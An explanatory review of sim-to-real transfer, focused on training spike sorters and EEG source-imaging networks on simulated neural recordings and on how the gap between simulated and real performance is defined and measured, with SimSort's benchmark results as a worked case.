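# Sim-to-real transfer in neural recordings, robots and AI agents: when it holds and where it breaks

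## What it means to train in simulation and work on real data

Sim-to-real transfer means training a system in simulation and then using it on real data or in the physical world. A simulator is a program with adjustable parameters that generates artificial data or an artificial environment. Neuroscientists might train a neural network to pick out the activity of single brain cells in artificial recordings, then use it on recordings from a live animal. Engineers might train a robot's walking controller on thousands of simulated copies of the robot at once before loading it onto the real robot. Roboticists developed most of the methods. Neuroscientists have adopted some of them for a different reason, and developers of language-model agents (programs that carry out tasks by using software tools) now train and test their agents in synthetic environments as well.

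### Why anyone trains on artificial data

Neurons signal by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode in brain tissue picks up the spikes of many nearby neurons at once, along with noise. Spike sorting means finding those spikes and assigning each one to the neuron that fired it. A network could learn this from examples with ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the system under test, but the electrode's own recording does not contain it. To get it, an experimenter has to place a second probe close enough to one neuron to detect its spikes beyond doubt, while the first electrode records the neighbourhood. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* (Neto, Lopes and colleagues, 2016) explains that this means moving the two probes blindly until they are within about 100 micrometres of each other.

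Paired recordings yield few usable neurons. According to *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting*, one team targeted 43 neurons in anaesthetised rats and got clear spikes on the outer electrode from 21 of them. Only 10 of those had spikes above 50 microvolts, against typical background noise of about 10. Even a successful recording provides the true spikes of only one neuron, and nobody knows how many others are firing. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (Magland, Jun and colleagues, 2020) describes a public benchmark of sorting programs assembled from the recordings of eleven laboratories. Known neurons are scarce there too. One paired set had 15, of which only 11 had a signal strong enough for any program to sort. A single wrong split or merge could change a program's average on that set by as much as 0.05 and decide which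 program came first.

A simulator avoids this problem because it records every spike behind the artificial voltage it produces. In *SimSort*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) generated 8,192 labelled recordings this way, containing more than 40,000 neurons in total, and trained a spike sorter only on those recordings.

Real attempts at a task are scarce in robotics. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward, which can take an enormous number of tries, many of them bad. On hardware, each try takes real time, someone has to reset the scene, and a bad try can damage the robot or hurt a bystander. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists the main bottlenecks as the cost of hardware, the dependence on people and the difficulty of automating the work. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory,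 2026) reports that the DROID project needed 50 collectors at 13 institutions and a year to gather 76,000 recorded robot attempts, while the developers of GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, generated 780,000 simulated ones in 11 hours. Comparing these counts understates the value of the real data a little, since a simulated attempt is only as good as the program's model of contact, materials and motors.

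### Parameters, training distributions and zero-shot transfer

A simulator's parameters are the numbers its user can set, such as the friction of a floor, the weight of a robot's arm, the conductivity of brain tissue or the level of electrical noise. Each complete set of values defines one simulated world. The training distribution is the range of cases that appear in training and how often each kind appears.

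A robot simulator has to approximate both how the state of the world changes after each action and what the sensors measure in that state. Similarly, a simulator of neural recordings has to approximate both how the cells behave and what the electrode records. Aljalbout and colleagues consider perfect fidelity in either part computationally infeasible, and also unnecessary, because a system can tolerate some differences. Theorists often idealise the situation further. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) treats the simulator as a set of environments, one for each parameter setting, and makes the strong assumption that one of them is the real world, though the learner does not know which. Statisticians call it misspecification when no setting reproduces the real process.

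Zero-shot transfer is sim-to-real transfer with no training on data from the real target, labelled or unlabelled. *Physical AI* points out that in robotics "zero-shot" usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the controller on the target robot. The engineers may still have used real data to set the simulator's parameters, rebuild a scene, pretrain the vision system or choose among several saved versions of the network. That last use is easy to overlook. If a team runs ten versions on the real robot and keeps the best, that version's score in those trials is partly due to luck, so the team needs fresh trials to find out how good it is.

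### The sim-to-real gap

The usual measure of what transfer costs is a subtraction. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a robot or agent chooses actions from what it observes. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

where $\psi$ is any measure of performance, applied identically on both sides. A policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. The same subtraction works for a spike sorter, with its accuracy in place of the success rate.

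It is hard to apply the measure identically in simulation and reality. A simulator may count a peg as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if the same peg would not hold in a real fixture, and then part of the gap comes from the scoring. Definitions of the gap also vary. Aljalbout and colleagues use "performance gap" for the absolute difference in scores and "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. Under their definition, a policy that does better in reality than in simulation has a positive performance gap, although subtracting its real score from its simulated score gives a negative number.

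Theorists tend to mean something else. Chen and colleagues define the gap as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}},$$

the expected reward of the best possible policy in the real world minus that of the transferred policy, also in the real world. The simulated score does not appear. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes the same comparison, with the terms in the opposite order, for a class of control problems that engineers score by cost.

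The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time both in simulation and on the real robot, on a task where the best possible policy would succeed 95% of the time. Subtracting the real score from the simulated one gives a gap of zero, while the theorists' definition gives 45 points. The theorists' definition is useful for proofs, such as Chen and colleagues' result that transfer can succeed under fairly mild conditions with no real training samples. It is much less useful in a laboratory, where nobody knows how well the best possible policy would do. From here on, "sim-to-real gap" means simulated performance minus real performance unless a work defines it otherwise.

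### Which data for training, which for testing

Developers usually begin by testing the network on simulated cases held out of training. Every answer is known, so they can count every error and see under which conditions the errors cluster. A poor score is hard to excuse, because the test cases come from the same simulator as the training data. A good score shows that the network has learned the simulator, but it is not direct evidence of how the network will perform on real data. For robots, a good score may not even show skill. Reinforcement learning can settle on behaviour that works only because of a flaw in the physics program, such as solid objects that pass slightly through each other or contacts that stick when they should slide. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with a finer time step or slightly different contact settings and discarding whatever stops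 working.

Training only on simulated data and testing on real data measures transfer directly, and is a stricter test than the common practice of adding artificial data to a real training set. *EMGFlow* (2026), a study of artificially generated muscle recordings, explains that real examples already establish what each class looks like, so even a mediocre generator can help by filling in between them. Without real examples, the artificial data must supply everything the classifier learns about each class. The study's generator was competitive with strong rivals when its output supplemented real data, but more clearly ahead when the classifier trained only on generated data.

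*Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) describes a limitation of this test. The score on real data drops if the artificial data leave out part of what happens in reality, but it can stay high if they cover reality and also include much that does not occur in it. A good score therefore does not show that the simulator is realistic. This hardly matters to anyone who only wants a working system, and domain randomisation (training across many simulator settings so that the real world may fall within their range) creates such extra variety on purpose.

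Testing on real recordings requires real ground truth, so the shortage of labels affects testing too. It takes fewer labels to test a model than to train one, but they have to come from the right conditions. Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, report that researchers have validated spike sorting almost entirely in simulations, in anaesthetised animals or in tissue outside the body. From new paired recordings in awake mice, they conclude that the conventional benchmarks probably overestimate how well sorters do in the awake brain. A common compromise is the hybrid recording, in which researchers add real spike waveforms at known times to real or artificial background noise. It supplies many more labelled neurons than a paired recording, but the researchers still choose when the added neurons fire, so hybrid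 data are a weaker test than fully real recordings.

Training on real data and testing in simulation is mainly a way to check the simulator. If a classifier that performs well on real data fails on simulated data, the simulated cases probably lie outside the real range. Success is weaker evidence, because the classifier can also succeed when the simulated cases cover only a small part of that range. This is the reverse of the blind spot above, so the two tests complement each other. Roboticists also use this arrangement as a substitute for hardware trials. SIMPLER, for instance, simulates real robot workspaces, and its developers checked whether it ranks policies in the same order as trials on the real robots do.

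### Systems that interpret and systems that act

A spike sorter only interprets a recording, whereas a robot acts, so the robot's errors change what it sees next. If a sorter misses a spike at the third second of a recording, the voltage at the fourth second is unaffected. But if a robot's hand closes a centimeter too early and knocks a cup over, the next camera image shows a scene that may never have come up in training.

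Ross and Bagnell quantified this in 2010 for a policy that learns by copying an expert, and *Physical AI* restates their result. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations the expert would meet, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the extra penalty can grow as $T^2\epsilon$, because there are roughly $T\epsilon$ chances of a first mistake and each may spoil up to $T$ of the steps that follow. With one error per thousand decisions and 100 decisions, a system that only interprets makes 0.1 errors on average, while the acting system's extra penalty can be of the order of 10 in the worst case. If mistakes are easy to undo and the training data include the situations that follow them, the extra penalty can grow in proportion to $T$ instead.

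The difference also affects how people can test spike sorters and robot policies. A laboratory can run any number of spike sorters on one real recording, years after the experiment. A recorded robot run contains only the consequences of the actions the robot took, so testing a new policy requires a new run, on hardware or in a simulator. Comparing the policy's choices with recorded ones is a poor substitute. In the robomimic study of robot imitation, the saved version of the network with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations did significantly worse at the task than the version with the highest success rate in actual runs.

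An interpreter's errors can still do harm. Saccomano and colleagues found that missed spikes concentrate where a neuron fires in a rapid burst while another neuron's spike overlaps with it. This pattern of errors can look like a timing relationship between two neurons, and a scientist may then report a connection that does not exist. Whether software counts as an interpreter also depends on how it is used. A spike sorter inside a brain-computer interface that moves a cursor is part of an acting system, because the user sees the cursor and responds to it.

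### Precision, recall and accuracy

Suppose a neuron fires 100 spikes during a ten-second recording. A sorter assigns 90 spikes to that neuron, and 80 of them match spikes it actually fired. The sorter has missed 20 spikes and wrongly assigned 10 to the neuron.

Precision is the share of reported spikes that are real, $80/90$, or about 0.89. Recall is the share of real spikes that the sorter reported, $80/100$, or 0.80. Accuracy in ordinary classification is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it would be nearly useless here. If we divide the ten seconds into 10,000 one-millisecond slots and score the sorter on whether each slot holds a spike, it is right in 9,970 of them, or 99.7%, but a program that reported no spikes would still score 99%.

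Spike sorting therefore defines accuracy in its own way, leaving out the empty slots:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches} + \text{misses} + \text{false positives}} = \frac{80}{80 + 20 + 10} \approx 0.73.$$

The silent program now scores zero. Like the F1 score, the measure balances precision against recall, but the two are not equal (F1 here would be 0.84). Magland and colleagues count a match when the reported and true spike times differ by no more than a millisecond. For each known neuron, they score only the sorter's best-fitting output unit, so a unit that corresponds to no neuron does not lower the score. Researchers can count such units in a simulation, where the true spike times of every neuron are known, but not in a paired recording, where they are known for only one.

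Reporting precision and recall separately also shows a difference between simulated and real tests that a single score would hide. On the paired recordings in SpikeForest, most sorters had much lower precision than recall. On the simulated recordings, precision was often higher than recall, which Magland and colleagues took as a sign that the simulations may not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real tissue. A developer who relied on the simulated results might have worked on missed spikes when false detections were the larger problem in real recordings. Whether a system trained in simulation works on real data or a real machine is therefore a separate question from whether its score in simulation could have predicted that.

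## How a biophysical model produces labelled recordings

Every spike in a simulated recording is labelled because the simulator computes the activity of its model cells first and then the recording, the reverse of spike sorting. It produces the recording with a forward model, the part of a simulator that computes what a sensor, here a nearby electrode, would pick up from hidden activity.

The physics of this step is fairly well established. *LFPy* (Lindén, Hagen and colleagues, 2014), which describes a widely used program of that name, says that one advantage of electrical recordings over brain scans of blood flow is that scientists understand how the measured signal arises. Most of the doubt about simulated recordings concerns the cells and settings used in the calculation, and whatever else a real electrode picks up.

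### From a model cell to a voltage in the tissue

The voltage across a neuron's membrane differs from place to place along its branches. A detailed model therefore cuts the cell into compartments, each small enough to have a single voltage. The currents at each compartment have to balance, so whatever flows in from its neighbours along the inside of the cell must leave through the membrane. For compartment $n$ in an unbranched stretch,

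$$\underbrace{G_n\,(V_{n+1}-V_n) + G_{n-1}\,(V_{n-1}-V_n)}_{\text{arriving from the neighbours}} = \underbrace{C_n\,\frac{dV_n}{dt} + \sum_k J_{n,k}}_{\text{leaving through the membrane}}.$$

$V_n$ is the membrane voltage of compartment $n$, and $G_n$ is the conductance between it and the next compartment, or how easily current passes between them. $C_n$ is the capacitance of the membrane, so the first term on the right is the current that charges it. The currents $J_{n,k}$ cross the membrane by other routes, such as synapses and the ion channels whose opening and closing produces the spike. NEURON, the standard program for this job, solves one such equation per compartment in small time steps.

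The whole right-hand side, written $I_n(t)$, is the total current crossing the membrane of compartment $n$. The second step adds up the effect of these currents at the electrode:

$$\phi(\mathbf{r},t) = \frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{I_n(t)}{|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}_n|}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the potential at the electrode's position $\mathbf{r}$ at time $t$, relative to a point infinitely far away. There are $N$ compartments, and compartment $n$ is at position $\mathbf{r}_n$, a distance $|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}_n|$ from the electrode. The tissue has conductivity $\sigma$, in siemens per metre. Each additional cell adds terms to the sum. Gratiy and colleagues (2018) explain in *BioNet* that NEURON's built-in tools do not compute this sum for an electrode surrounded by many cells, so LFPy runs on top of NEURON to compute it. LFPy can also spread each compartment's current along a line instead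 of concentrating it at a point, which matters close to the cell.

The two steps are slightly inconsistent, because the first assumes a constant potential outside the cell and the second computes how that potential varies. The error should be small, since potentials in the tissue typically differ by about a hundredth of the voltage across a membrane. Accepting this error allows Lindén and colleagues to simulate tens of thousands of neurons.

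### Why the signal fades quickly with distance

The membrane currents of a whole cell add up to zero at every moment, so current that leaves the cell in one place must enter it in another. A model neuron with only one compartment therefore produces no potential outside the cell. A model needs at least two compartments to produce one, a source where current flows out and a sink where it flows in.

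Suppose 1 nanoampere flows out of a cell 50 micrometres from the electrode, in tissue with an assumed conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre. On its own this source would produce

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{4\pi \times 0.3 \times 50\times 10^{-6}} \approx 5.3 \text{ microvolts}.$$

If the same current re-enters the cell 20 micrometres further along the same line, 70 micrometres from the electrode, this sink contributes −3.8 microvolts and leaves a total of about 1.5. If both points move 50 micrometres further away, to 100 and 120 micrometres, the contributions become 2.65 and −2.21 microvolts, which leaves about 0.44. The pair's signal has fallen by 71%, whereas the potential of a lone source would have halved, as $1/r$ predicts. At much greater distances, each doubling of the distance leaves a quarter of the pair's signal. A real cell has many compartments that do not lie on one line, so the exact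 rate of decline depends on the cell's shape and orientation.

This steep decline limits how many cells an electrode can distinguish. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) reports that sorters can separate neurons within about 50 micrometres of the electrode tip. Between there and about 140 micrometres, they can detect spikes but cannot tell which neuron fired them, and beyond that the spikes merge into the background noise. A sphere with a radius of 140 micrometres has about 22 times the volume of one with a radius of 50, so if cells are spread evenly, there are roughly twenty detectable but inseparable neurons for each one that a sorter could isolate.

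### Putting a labelled recording together

Many simulators take their cells from the Blue Brain Project, which built detailed models of neurons in the part of a young rat's cortex that processes touch. SimSort's developers used 206 of these models, from all six layers of the cortex, and kept the layer 6 models for testing. The simulator MEArec (Buccino and Einevoll, 2020) comes with 13 of the models, all from layer 5.

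For SimSort, Zhang and colleagues simulated each cell for the full 600 seconds of a recording, so the shape of every spike reflects the state of the cell at that moment, including the after-effects of earlier spikes. They injected the cell body with a fluctuating current scaled to the smallest current that triggers a spike, and used the times of the voltage peaks inside the cell as the true spike times. They then placed five cells and a four-contact electrode at random in a cube 100 micrometres wide. Generating the dataset took about 5,000 processor hours.

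MEArec saves time by simulating only a few spikes per cell model. LFPy then computes the waveform each spike would produce at the electrode with the cell in many positions and orientations. These waveforms, called templates, form a library. To make a recording, MEArec draws random spike times, inserts a template at each one and adds noise. On a laptop processor, simulating the 13 cell models took about 130 seconds and building the template library took minutes more. After that, generating a ten-minute recording of six neurons on four contacts took 7 seconds.

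SimSort's simulation generates the spike times, while MEArec takes them as input, but the labels are exact in both cases. MEArec's labels also include each neuron's type, position, orientation and noise-free waveform, so the same recordings could train a network to locate or classify cells.

MEArec's shortcut means that changes in spike shape have to come from a rule. When a neuron fires a rapid burst, its spikes, recorded outside the cell, become smaller and wider. MEArec imitates this by shrinking the template, and optionally stretching it, according to how many spikes came just before and how close together they were. Buccino and Einevoll acknowledge that the rule misses changes that depend on the cell's shape, and that capturing these would require a full simulation. The user also sets how often spikes from neighbouring cells coincide. In more elaborate simulators, this timing emerges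 from synapses between detailed model cells. One SpikeForest dataset made this way contains 708 connected neurons. Magland and colleagues describe such simulators as more faithful but slower.

### Why detailed cells do not bring realistic noise

Neither equation contains a term for recording noise. The volume-conductor formula adds up only the currents of the simulated cells, so with five cells in a small cube, the trace is nearly flat whenever none of them is firing. The noise current in SimSort is there to make the cells fire and does not add recording noise to the trace.

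A real trace always contains background signal. Some of it is spikes from cells too far away to identify, which the same equations could produce if someone simulated enough cells. In *AECuration*, which presents a method for discarding false spikes, Li, Reddy and colleagues (2025) list other sources, including muscle activity, breathing, movement, power-line interference and amplifier noise. A better model of ion channels would not reproduce any of these.

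MEArec offers five kinds of noise to add to the simulated spikes. Four are Gaussian, with or without correlation between neighbouring contacts, and with either a flat frequency spectrum or a more realistic one. The fifth sums the spikes of 300 distant neurons, each at most 10 microvolts, adds some Gaussian noise and scales the total to the level the user chooses. The best Gaussian version has a spectrum and correlations similar to those of the distant-neuron noise, but its distribution is symmetrical. Distant-neuron noise is skewed towards negative values, because the largest peak of a spike is usually negative. Since many sorters search for negative peaks, symmetrical noise probably gives a network too few examples of the background events it could mistake for spikes.

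Users still often choose simple noise. Li and colleagues trained their network on MEArec recordings with plain Gaussian noise of 10 microvolts. *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* (2022) used 5 microvolts, uncorrelated between contacts. Simple noise is reasonable for isolating the effect of overlapping spikes, but it is a weaker choice for training a network that has to work on real tissue. ViSAPy, another simulator, fits its noise to unlabelled experimental recordings.

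### Drift, uneven tissue and the probe

Brain tissue moves relative to the probe, sometimes slowly as it settles after insertion and sometimes in jumps. This drift changes the shape of a neuron's spikes on every contact. MEArec simulates drift only if the user requests it. Each cell then moves back and forth along a straight line (by default at 5 micrometres per minute), jumps every 20 seconds, or does both.

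A simulator that leaves out probe motion makes spike sorting look much easier than it is. Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting*, tested the individual steps of modern sorters on simulated recordings with 500 neurons. On a recording without motion, the best clustering method found 420 of them when given the exact spike times. All the methods did far worse when the simulator moved the cells during the same activity, even after standard software corrected for the motion. The software estimates the motion accurately. The main difficulty is undoing it, because the software has to estimate voltages at points between the contacts, and this blurs the waveforms. Garcia and colleagues conclude that probe motion is the main bottleneck for all modern sorters.

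The volume-conductor formula also assumes that tissue conducts equally well everywhere and in every direction. Real tissue can conduct better in some directions than in others, and its conductivity changes at the surface of the cortex and at the border between grey and white matter. An error in a uniform $\sigma$ is fairly harmless because it multiplies every voltage by the same factor. Uneven conductivity is a bigger problem because it changes the relative size of a spike on different contacts, which sorters use to tell neurons apart. Lindén and colleagues note that the formula can be extended to cover uneven conductivity.

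The probe obstructs current. Using more detailed physical simulations, Buccino, Kuchta and colleagues found in 2019 that probes change the size of the recorded signals, especially probes with many contacts on a flat surface. MEArec approximates such a probe as an infinite insulating sheet. It also lets the branches of cells pass through the probe, because reshaping every cell would take too long. Buccino and Einevoll say it is unclear how much the probe's effect on the signal matters for spike sorting. They also say that movement artefacts in freely moving animals are hard to simulate, and they argue that nobody should validate a sorter on simulated recordings alone.

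### Networks of simplified neurons with known connections

Training a network to infer which neurons connect to which requires simulated data that cover many interacting cells for a long time. Because detailed cells are slow to simulate, researchers usually reduce each neuron to a single compartment. Such a neuron produces no extracellular potential, for the reason given above, so these simulators output lists of spike times and no voltage trace. This is the output a perfect spike sorter would deliver. Unless someone adds sorting errors, the training data lack the missed and misassigned spikes that can look like a connection in real data.

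The most common simplified neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward reliable machine learning models for neural circuit inference*, use the version

$$\tau_m\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V-V_{\text{rest}}) - \frac{g_E}{g_L}(V-E_E) - \frac{g_I}{g_L}(V-E_I) + \frac{I_{\text{noise}}}{g_L}.$$

The first term on the right pulls the voltage $V$ back to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ of −70 millivolts, and the time constant $\tau_m$ (15 milliseconds here) sets how fast this happens. The excitatory conductance $g_E$ pulls $V$ towards $E_E = 0$ millivolts, and the inhibitory conductance $g_I$ pulls it towards $E_I = -75$ millivolts. The leak conductance $g_L$ is 10 nanosiemens. $I_{\text{noise}}$ is a slowly fluctuating current that represents input from the rest of the brain. The equation does not describe the spike itself, so when $V$ reaches −55 millivolts,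 the model records a spike, resets $V$ to −70 millivolts and holds it there for 2 milliseconds.

A steady current of 150 picoamperes would raise the resting voltage by $150/10 = 15$ millivolts, exactly to the threshold. Sun, Lu and colleagues varied the average current from 150 to 180 (apparently in picoamperes, given the other units) in their tests of background input. An average current in this range keeps the neuron close enough to firing for individual inputs to affect the timing of its spikes.

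In adaptive-threshold models, the threshold jumps up after each spike and then decays, so a neuron that has just fired is harder to excite again. This reproduces the way firing slows in many real neurons under constant input, and it adds little computation.

The simulation program specifies the connections between neurons. Each spike of neuron $i$ raises a conductance in neuron $j$ by an amount proportional to a weight $w_{i\to j}$, and the conductance then decays. The simulator therefore provides labels for which neurons are connected and for each connection's direction, strength and type (excitatory or inhibitory). In a living brain, an experimenter can check only a few pairs of neurons.

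The labels do not show whether the spike trains resemble real ones. Two unconnected neurons can fire together because a third neuron drives both, and experiments usually do not record that third neuron. In one of the study's circuits, 40 neurons fire at random and all feed a single target. Each unconnected pair in this circuit consists of two of those 40, which have no common input, so these pairs are easier to recognise as unconnected than many in a real brain. The study also uses a network of 100 interconnected neurons, where common input does arise.

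The overall state of the network also matters. When excitation and inhibition balance, the correlation between two connected neurons can become very weak. In networks with strong internal connections, unconnected neurons can stay correlated however long the recording lasts. Sun, Lu and colleagues varied the properties of cells and inputs but did not control which of these states the network was in, which they list as a limitation.

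### Neural mass models and scalp EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, centimetres away from the neurons. *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity* (Hagen and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of LFPy that can compute EEG from detailed neuron models, but a visible signal needs a great many of them. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026) gives the contribution of a single synaptic event as about 20 femtoampere-metres (current multiplied by the distance it travels) and that of a typical scalp response as about 10 nanoampere-metres. A typical response would therefore need about half a million events even if they all occurred at once and pointed the same way, and the review refers to millions of synapses.

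Neural mass models avoid this by describing the average behaviour of whole populations. The Jansen-Rit model represents a patch of cortex with three: pyramidal cells, excitatory interneurons and inhibitory interneurons. Each population converts the average firing rate it receives into an average membrane voltage, and then converts that voltage into its own firing rate through a fixed nonlinear curve. The first conversion spreads each input over time according to

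$$h(t) = Q\,q\,t\,e^{-qt}, \qquad t>0,$$

where $Q$ sets the strength of the response and $q$ its speed. With $Q = 5.5$ millivolts and $q = 0.1$ per millisecond, the response peaks after 10 milliseconds at about 2 millivolts. Because the populations excite and inhibit each other, changing these few numbers can turn ordinary background activity into the rhythms of a seizure. Sun, Sohrabpour and colleagues (2024), in *Seizure Sources Can Be Imaged from Scalp EEG*, ran about 210,000 simulations of a version with an additional, faster inhibitory population, to find settings that produce different seizure patterns. They used these to train DeepSIF, a network that estimates where in the brain an EEG signal comes from.

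The next step joins the model to a head. Pyramidal cells stand side by side, at right angles to the surface of the cortex, so their currents add up to one dipole, a source and a sink close together as in the worked example. Physicists can calculate the voltage that a dipole of unit strength at each location would produce at each electrode. The simulated EEG is then

$$\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{S} + \mathbf{N},$$

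where $\mathbf{S}$ holds the strength of every source over time, $\mathbf{A}$ holds the calculated voltages per unit of strength, $\mathbf{N}$ is noise and $\mathbf{M}$ holds the voltages at the electrodes. DeepSIF's simulator has 994 cortical regions and 76 electrodes, so $\mathbf{A}$ has 76 rows and 994 columns. The labels are the active regions and the waveform in each, which no scalp recording provides.

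Many of this generator's simplifications are in $\mathbf{A}$. Sun, Sohrabpour and colleagues computed $\mathbf{A}$ for one template head with three layers and applied the trained network to every patient. Three-layer models leave out the highly conductive fluid around the brain and treat the skull as uniform, although it has a spongy layer between two hard ones. Phillips and colleagues cite published conductivities of 5 to 10 millisiemens per metre for hard skull bone and 16 to 40 for spongy bone. They warn that using a single value for the skull can shift the estimated location of a source by several centimetres.

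The simulated brain activity is also simplified. The sources lie only in the cortex, each training example contains a single active patch, and the seizure does not travel across the brain. Sun, Sohrabpour and colleagues argue that this is adequate for the first seconds of a seizure, the part they analysed. Their simulator does not model eye movements or muscle activity, which can both overwhelm the brain signal in a real EEG during a seizure. They therefore removed these artifacts from the patients' recordings before giving the recordings to the network.

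## Finding spikes and neurons with networks trained only on simulations

A spike sorter detects spikes and then assigns them to neurons. The traditional detector is a voltage threshold. Whenever the trace crosses it, the program cuts out a few milliseconds of voltage from every contact. It then reduces each waveform to a few numbers and groups similar ones into clusters, one for each presumed neuron. Errors in detection carry over to assignment, since clustering cannot recover a spike that the detector missed. The widely used KiloSort programs combine the two steps. They learn a template for each neuron and look for the set of spike times at which the templates add up to the recorded voltage.

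Neural networks can do either job, but they need examples to learn from. Some earlier networks learned from real recordings that an existing program had sorted. CEED, for instance, was trained on spikes sorted by KiloSort2.5. Such a network may inherit the older program's mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but simulated labels do not have this problem.

### How SimSort detects and assigns spikes

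SimSort uses a separate network for each task. Both networks were trained on the simulated recordings described earlier, which imitate those of a tetrode, an electrode with four contacts. The cell models cover 30 types of neuron, and the types from layer 6 of the cortex appear only in the test.

The detector is a transformer, a type of network that can relate each moment of the signal to every other moment in the same stretch. It receives the four voltage traces after filtering and outputs a probability $\hat y_t$ that a spike occurs at time $t$. Training minimises

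$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(w_p\, y_t\log\hat y_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-\hat y_t)\Big),$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the simulator produced a spike at that moment and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the number of time points. The weight $w_p$ makes a missed spike more costly. Spikes are so rare that without it, a detector could achieve a low loss by almost never reporting one.

Assignment cannot be ordinary classification, because the neurons in a new recording are not the ones in the training set. The second network therefore learns a measure of similarity. It turns each waveform $X$ into a list of numbers $f(X)$, called an embedding, and training compares three waveforms at a time: $X$, another spike $X^+$ from the same neuron, and a spike $X^-$ from a different one. The loss is

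$$\max\Big(0,\ \|f(X)-f(X^+)\|^2 - \|f(X)-f(X^-)\|^2 + \alpha\Big).$$

If the margin $\alpha$ is 1 and the squared distances are 0.4 to the same neuron's spike and 0.9 to the other neuron's, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to the other neuron's spike is larger by at least the margin. This kind of training, called contrastive learning, pulls related examples together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Choosing the three waveforms correctly requires the simulator's labels.

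On a new recording, SimSort runs the detector, cuts out the waveforms and keeps only the strongest patterns in each one to reduce noise. It then computes the embeddings, compresses them further with UMAP, a standard method, and clusters the result. None of these steps requires labels from the new recording. Zhang and colleagues tried several compression and clustering methods on their hybrid test recordings, and UMAP with mean-shift clustering gave the highest accuracy. Choosing a method this way uses labelled test data, even though it doesn't train the networks.

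The simulated traces contain no recording noise, so the networks have to learn to tolerate it through augmentation, the random alteration of training examples. Zhang and colleagues added noise, rescaled the signal and shifted it slightly in time on randomly chosen contacts. This is a simple method related to domain randomisation, but it alters the finished signal rather than the simulator's parameters.

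### The scores in simulation and outside it

Zhang and colleagues compared SimSort with older sorters on five test sets. The table gives the accuracy of SimSort and of the most accurate older sorter on each set, with the standard error of the mean.

| Test set | SimSort | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulation, 20 recordings | 0.85 ± 0.02 | MountainSort4, 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| Hybrid without drift, 9 recordings | 0.62 ± 0.04 | KiloSort, 0.60 ± 0.02 |
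| Hybrid with drift, 9 recordings | 0.56 ± 0.03 | IronClust, 0.54 ± 0.03 |
| WaveClus easy, 12 recordings | 0.75 ± 0.06 | MountainSort4, 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| WaveClus difficult, 8 recordings | 0.71 ± 0.10 | MountainSort4, 0.48 ± 0.16 |

SimSort has the highest average on every set, but four of the five leads are only 0.01 or 0.02, smaller than the standard errors. In the paper's own significance tests, SimSort had no reliable lead over KiloSort on the hybrid recordings without drift, IronClust on those with drift, or MountainSort4 on the difficult WaveClus set. An early preprint described SimSort as "significantly outperforming existing methods". The abstract Zhang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 instead reports "consistent improvements", which fits the results better.

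SimSort's measured lead is much larger on the difficult WaveClus set, at 0.23, but eight recordings are too few to establish the size of its advantage. MountainSort4's standard error of 0.16 across those recordings implies a standard deviation of about 0.45, close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1, so it must have sorted some recordings well and almost completely failed on others. SimSort was more consistent, which could be valuable in practice.

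The results for precision and recall are more mixed. According to the preprint's text, SimSort had the best recall on the hybrid recordings with drift, but in its table IronClust's recall is 0.71 and SimSort's is 0.63. SimSort had slightly higher precision than IronClust (0.69 against 0.65), and KiloSort had the highest, 0.72. A scientist who mainly wants to miss as few spikes as possible would have reason to choose IronClust.

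SimSort's accuracy drops by 0.23 from the held-out simulation to the hybrid recordings without drift. By the usual definition, this is its sim-to-real gap, if hybrid recordings count as real. But MountainSort4, which was not trained on simulations, drops by 0.25 between the same two tests. Most of SimSort's drop is therefore probably due to the hybrid test being harder, with 10 to 15 neurons per recording instead of five. With drift, the drop is 0.29 for SimSort and 0.48 for MountainSort4. These comparisons are better evidence for SimSort than its small lead over IronClust, because they suggest that training on simulated cells made it no more fragile than a conventional program, and possibly less.

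KiloSort scored higher on the hybrid recordings without drift (0.60) than on the simulated test (0.49). It had the lowest average of the five sorters in simulation but came second of nine on the hybrid set.

### Which part of SimSort transfers best

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two networks separately. On the hybrid recordings without drift, the detector reached a recall of 0.84, against 0.71 for a voltage threshold, with almost the same precision (0.82 against 0.81). With drift, the recalls were 0.82 and 0.70. The threshold had an advantage in this comparison, because Zhang and colleagues tuned it on these recordings but ran the detector without adjustment.

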